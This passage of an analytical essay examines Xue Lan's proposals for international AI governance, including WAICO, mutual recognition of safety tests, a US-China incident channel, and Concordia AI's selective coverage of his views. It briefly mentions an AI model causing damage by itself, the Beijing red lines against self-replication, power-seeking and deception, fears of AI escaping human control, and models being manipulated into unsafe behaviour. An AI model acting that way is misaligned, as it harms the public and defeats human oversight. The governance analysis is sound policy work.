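Xue answered a version of this objection in July 2026, in an interview with People's Daily that Pekingnology translated. He called it "a complete misconception" that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas. The UN has 193 members, the power to convene them and the legitimacy to shame a country that ignores its decisions. But many issues still need concrete action, which WAICO would supply as a complement to the UN. UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

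The treaty partly supports this answer. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, notes that WAICO's functions include coordinating rules and technical standards, promoting interoperability and encouraging convergence with the UN process. WAICO will also have a council that can take decisions, a secretariat and annual contributions from members. The AI summits have nothing comparable. WAICO covers only civilian AI, so military issues would remain with the major powers or the UN.

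Whether WAICO can act is less certain. The treaty needs three ratifications to enter into force. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China became the first country to ratify it only in November 2026. WAICO was still a signed agreement without a working council when Xue called it an important step. Magliveras warns that if few other signatories follow, WAICO could begin work as little more than an arrangement between two or three states, because the threshold is so low.

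Outside observers disagree about what WAICO will do. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak think tank, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions through which China hopes to normalise its approach. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank, thinks it looks mostly like a container for projects that China already runs with individual countries. If she is right, WAICO would add little overlap but would not supply the missing middle layer. China's own account in November emphasised practical partnerships and capacity building in the Global South, according to EconoTimes, which fits Xue's training programme better than his testing framework.

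### Whether other countries would accept the tests

Of the two leading AI powers, only China has joined WAICO. Most of the other members can use advanced models but do not build them. Mutual recognition among members would save them from repeating one another's tests, but it would not bridge the division Xue complains about, between the Chinese and American sides.

Magliveras expects some governments never to join WAICO because they already have their own binding rules, and gives the EU as an example. But countries can recognise WAICO's tests without joining. The EU could, in principle, accept a report from any competent laboratory that followed an agreed method. Kenya signed the WAICO treaty and was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Xue criticises as exclusive, so it could also help to connect the two.

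A more practical difficulty is who would do the testing in China. China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that it had no dedicated staff or budget. Chinese universities and state laboratories could run the tests instead, but foreign governments would want to know how independent they were.

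Xue replies that testing is technical enough to avoid the worst political disputes. This is true of some tests, such as whether a model gives dangerous medical advice, but less convincing for the tests that matter most to him. A government that measures how well a model can attack computer networks learns something of military value and would hesitate to share the details with a rival.

Open models could partly solve this problem. Anyone can download a Chinese open model, so a laboratory in London or Nairobi could repeat a WAICO test without asking China's permission. If the results matched, WAICO's methods would gain credibility among governments that distrust China, its founder. China might benefit as well. Blablová, writing in the CEIAS collection, notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and suggests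 that WAICO could encourage more rigorous testing. Outsiders cannot fully examine closed models without the developer's cooperation.

### The channel between China and the United States

Xue argues that global institutions have often rested on a prior agreement among the major powers. On 30 April 2026 he made the case for such cooperation at a Capitol Hill meeting chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. He told Sanders that international efforts were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be", and blamed geopolitics, uncertainty about the risks and the slowness of governance, according to I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He did not use the term "regime complex". He proposed that the United States and China work together on safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols, and help poorer countries build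 capacity.

By July he was less hopeful about Washington. In the interview that Pekingnology translated, he said he saw "little reason to expect more" from the United States for now on global governance initiatives, and that this made China's leadership more important. The October article still calls for talks with Washington, but its plans for capacity building rely on WAICO and Chinese models and do not mention the joint programme he had suggested in April.

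Xue expected the priority for the first round of official talks to be a mechanism for each government to notify the other of risks from frontier models. He described this as technical and non-political, but enough to create basic strategic trust. His article, published on 8 October, refers to the first round as still to come, but it was already out of date. On 21 September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposed notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Three days later, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue.

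The September summit in Washington then produced much of what Xue expected. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in or by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements. The passages on the channel do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

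An incident channel may also be narrower than Xue's mechanism. Suppose a company discovers during testing that its unreleased model can disable a widely used power-grid system. If governments had to notify each other of risks, the company's government would warn the other side at once. If they only had to report incidents, it might wait until someone using the model, or the model acting by itself, had caused damage, when the warning would be much less useful.

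The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

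At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xue was broadly right that the two governments could agree on a channel for warnings. But his layered scheme also needs their agreements to become multilateral rules, and Trump's rejection of that step is a serious obstacle. Until this changes, other countries will have to rely on what the two governments choose to tell them.

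### Who would write and enforce the rules

Xue does not say who should write the interface rules. The UN is the obvious candidate under Jiang and Jiang's reading of "main channel", but Xue considers its procedures too slow. ISO could write a testing method, though its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. WAICO's treaty gives it the relevant function and allows a vote when consensus fails. Two-thirds of all members must attend, and a decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, as few as 18 votes could be enough, and countries outside WAICO would have little reason to feel bound by the result.

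Food safety shows how an interface rule can gain force. A WTO agreement that took effect in 1995 presumes that a national food rule is lawful if it conforms to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a separate body run by two UN agencies. That year, Codex members voted 33 to 29 to approve limits for several growth hormones in beef. The EU, which banned beef treated with these hormones, had to justify its stricter rule scientifically, and in 1998 it lost a WTO case over the ban.

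The example supports Xue's belief that one institution can use another's technical work. It also suggests that his technical layer would soon become political, because governments fight harder over standards that have legal consequences. The Codex link has force because the WTO can authorise trade sanctions, a power that no AI institution has. Enforcement of AI standards would therefore depend on national governments, which could require a recognised test before they buy a model or allow companies to sell it.

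### Trust in a scheme close to Chinese policy

Xue presents his proposals as a way to carry out China's programme. He devotes a third of the article's main sections to how Xi's July speech and related policies answer the world's concerns about AI. Tsinghua is also close to the government's campaign for WAICO. In October, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang welcomed support for WAICO from the advisory board of the university's business school, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

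Critics see a political purpose in the institutions Xue favours. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Basu (2026) predicted that China would use WAICO to build agreement among friendly states and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Basu also worried that Chinese models might censor political content wherever people used them. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's proposed new institutions. The signatures in July made that judgement out of date, although signing a treaty does not mean accepting China's views on censorship or state control.

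Xue also acknowledges a commercial interest in helping other countries adopt AI. He told People's Daily that the benefits "flow both ways", because Chinese companies would find customers and learn from new applications. He responds to fears of dependence by arguing that open models let countries build systems under their own control and suited to their own languages and cultures. A country that has the weights can keep using and modifying a model without the developer's permission, but it may still depend on foreign chips, engineers and later versions.

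Governments that distrust WAICO could still use the idea of interface rules. Klein and Patrick, writing from Washington in 2024, also wanted to match tasks to institutions of different sizes. A shared testing method would work just as well if ISO published it, national institutes adopted it one by one, and WAICO was only one of several organisations that accepted the results.

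## How Concordia AI has reported Xue Lan's views

Xue publishes much of his work on AI governance in Chinese, so English readers depend partly on other people's summaries. Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, is a regular source of these. At the China Development Forum in March 2024, Xue called AI a typical regime complex. Concordia covered his appearance but left out that argument and concentrated on his warnings about dangerous AI.

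### What Concordia is and what it publishes

Concordia, founded by its chief executive, Brian Tse, advises on AI safety policy in China, supports Chinese technical research and promotes international cooperation. It publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China and the report series *State of AI Safety in China* for foreign readers. The series began in October 2023, and new editions followed in May 2024, in 2025 and in July 2026. Concordia also runs Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety, a website of translations, to which it added writings by Xue in spring 2024.

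According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Tse shared the first report at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, and Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind. By May 2024 the newsletter had over 700 subscribers in AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the media.

Concordia states on the 2024 report's conflicts of interest page that no government or political group funds it or is affiliated with it. It also discloses that it has taken consulting fees from unnamed companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says none of this business was related to the report.

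Concordia's working relationships may matter more than the fees. It serves as deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, a trade body overseen by four central government departments. It also co-wrote a framework for managing frontier AI risks with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, as AI Frontiers noted. These ties give Concordia good access, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the institutions it covers.

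Concordia also advocates its own positions on AI safety. Tse wrote a Time magazine article titled *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 he called for international agreement on red lines for AI, according to Concordia AI's transcript.

Even so, its reporting is often unflattering to China. The 2024 report found that national leaders had not publicly made AI safety a higher priority, that the government had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months, and that disclosures by Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Shanghai AI Lab showed no testing for the most serious risks. Any slant in Concordia's coverage comes mostly from its choice of subjects. The report covers only "frontier AI risks", meaning dangers from the most capable general models and from specialised systems in fields such as bioengineering.

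### The remarks of March 2024

Issue 13 of AI Safety in China, from early April 2024, covers Xue's interview with China Newsweek on 19 March, his remarks at the China Development Forum on 24 March, and his comments in a roundtable that the Chinese media platform Intellectuals published on 26 March.

Most of the summary comes from the interview. Besides the safety bottom line, Xue called for banning military uses of AI, stopping extremist groups from misusing it, and preventing artificial general intelligence from escaping human control. At the roundtable he supported open-source development but again gave priority to a global mechanism for preventing and controlling risks.

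In one sentence on the China Development Forum, Concordia reports that Xue discussed geopolitics between China and the United States and called for better cooperation between them. In the organisers' summary, geopolitics is the last of his five challenges, and the regime complex, which Concordia omitted, comes immediately before it. The term "regime complex" does not appear in issue 13 or in the May 2024 report, the next edition after Xue used it. The first report came out five months before he used the term.

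Concordia may have omitted the "regime complex" idea for innocent reasons. Xue spent only a few sentences on it, and the term is academic jargon that Geopolitechs also left out. But the omission matters to anyone studying AI institutions, because Klein and Patrick had just observed in their Carnegie Endowment paper that few analysts had explicitly described AI governance as a regime complex. Concordia did not tell its readers that an adviser to the Chinese government had now done so.

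Translation adds another uncertainty because the Chinese word 安全 covers both "safety" (protection against accidents and misuse) and "security" (protection of AI systems against attack). Concordia says in the 2024 report that it writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. Issue 13 uses "safety" alone for Xue's bottom lines, but "safety or security" for the model certification that Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, proposed at the same roundtable. Xue's worry about loss of control fits "safety" well, but his worry about extremist groups could fall under either word.

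Concordia called the remarks "probably the strongest public statements" Xue had made on AI safety. It inferred that China's diplomats might be open to international safety standards and bottom lines.

The inference was cautious and turned out to be reasonable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, records that ministers from more than 30 countries discussed safety bottom lines at a roundtable China held in Shanghai in July 2024. But Xue, a professor, was not the best evidence for the inference, because public statements by the premier and the foreign minister are a more direct guide to Chinese diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang had already spoken of red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for human control of AI and for an international governance institution under the UN. Concordia's own May 2024 report includes both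 statements.

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the China Development Forum on the same day as Xue. He warned that AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but Concordia noted that he announced no new official positions.

### The Beijing statement on red lines

The May 2024 report names Xue only as a signatory of a statement on AI red lines. Twenty-four scientists and governance experts signed it after the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and British government officials.

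The statement lists five things that AI systems must not do:

- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- help people develop weapons, including biological and chemical ones
- carry out cyberattacks
- deceive people

To enforce these limits, the signatories wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds. They also asked for ways to measure how close a model comes to a red line, and for more than a third of AI research and development money to go to safety.

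The red lines are a specific version of the bottom line that Xue described in general terms eight days later. They do not solve most of the institutional problem he describes, because each government would keep its own register and the proposals include no way to decide whose test results count.

A signature is also weak evidence of what one person thinks. Zhang Hongjiang signed too, but at the roundtable later that month he supported spending at least 10 or 15% of research money on safety, less than half the share called for in the statement. Xue may have had reservations too. His interviews and articles are a better guide to his priorities, but the May 2024 report left them out.

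### The association launched in Paris

Xue next appeared prominently in Concordia's coverage in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which describes a side event at the Paris AI summit that February where he introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its eight founding members were Tsinghua and Peking universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two think tanks with government ties. One of the laboratories was Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia's partner on the risk framework.

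Despite the partnership, Concordia reported that the association claimed government backing but that no government representative had publicly endorsed it. Concordia also raised questions about the association's domestic mandate and its ability to test models. Four months later, the fullest study of the association, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), also found its relationship with the government unclear.

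Concordia's account of the launch omits a document directly relevant to Xue's later argument, which Singer and colleagues reprint. The association shared the document at the event, which Xue's institute co-hosted. It proposes a framework with the UN as "the central platform for governance consultations". National safety institutes would lead discussions of common risks and share good practice, and standards organisations would work together. The framework is an early version of the division of labour that Xue set out in October 2026, but it lacks the separate layer for talks between major powers. Xue may not have written the document, but it shows that his circle was presenting such ideas to foreigners in English twenty months before his article.

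Singer and colleagues also note that the association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. They suggest that the English name may stress safety for foreign audiences. Some of the emphasis on safety that English readers see may therefore come from the Chinese institutions themselves rather than from Concordia's choice of what to report.

### What the selection leaves out

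Concordia says in its review of 2024 that, for lack of data and space, the section on expert opinion concentrates on people who have voiced concern about frontier risks, and it acknowledges that other Chinese experts see things differently. Xue is clearly one of the concerned experts. But the coverage of March 2024 suggests that Concordia also selects among an expert's remarks, which it does not mention. It gave several lines to Xue's fear of losing control of AI and none to his explanation of why the world's institutions struggle to respond.

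Concordia AI does cover institutions. Its *AI Safety in China #23* reported China's campaign for what became WAICO, and *AI Safety in China #24* reported a proposal by a World Internet Conference committee for a UN-centred framework. In spring 2026, Concordia also reported a call by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, for the mutual recognition of safety evaluations, half a year before Xue made this WAICO's first task. Concordia treats such proposals as news about particular organisations and leaves out Xue's argument about how the organisations fit together. A reader could therefore learn that he wants a safety bottom line without learning why he thinks it would be hard to agree on one.

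In July 2026 Xue spoke at Concordia AI's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, part of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, along with Bengio, Zhou and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. The heading of Concordia's 11 August summary named three subjects: open-weight models, recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems) and global AI governance. Global AI governance is Xue's main field, while the other two subjects reflect Concordia's focus on frontier risk. As the organiser, Concordia could shape the discussion as well as report on it.

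Other English sources cover different parts of his views and work. On the Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance* (2026), he discussed how regulators can keep pace with a fast-moving technology. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance described a forum where he presented a draft index of countries' AI capacity and participants stressed help for developing countries and compatible rules. Pekingnology's translation of his People's Daily interview contains much more about WAICO and the UN, but it has its own bias because People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper.

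Like Concordia, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, presents Xue mainly as someone alarmed about AI. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* lists him among "prominent scientists" worried about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. Xue did sign statements about extreme risks, but MIRI's description doesn't mention that much of his work concerns how governments and institutions behave.

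### How far Xue speaks for the government

Foreign readers care about Xue's views partly because they hope to learn what China will do. The study by Singer and colleagues gives some grounds for this hope. Academics are often the main channel for policy ideas in China, and Xue has held official roles for years. In 2021, the science ministry advisory body he chaired published ethical norms for AI that called for keeping AI under human control at all times. Chinese leaders were making the same demand abroad by 2024.

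That sequence is consistent with Xue having influenced officials but does not prove it. Fu Ying had led work on principles for "controllable" AI as early as 2019, so the idea was already circulating among several advisers. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese universities keep their research in line with national goals. When Xue and the government agree, he may have persuaded officials or may be explaining what they already want.

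In April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign the association's founders might be influencing the leadership. But they also found that the founders held a minority position in a policy community that cared mostly about development and competitiveness, and that the government probably backed the association chiefly to gain a place in international discussions. As of June 2025, the founders' success abroad had not led to stricter safety policy in China.

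Senior Chinese officials say much the same as Xue about losing control of AI, so his warnings are a fair guide to what officials will say on the subject. But his warnings are little help in predicting what the government will require of Chinese companies.

Xue's support for WAICO in the October 2026 article tells foreigners little about where policy will go next, because the article builds on a programme the government had already announced. His proposal for mutual recognition has better independent support. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou raised the idea on 31 March 2026, at the first meeting of an official group on AI safety standards that he chairs. The group's vice-chairs come from bodies that include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the national computer emergency response team. Zhou asked only that China explore mutual recognition,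 but his role gives him a direct part in writing China's standards.
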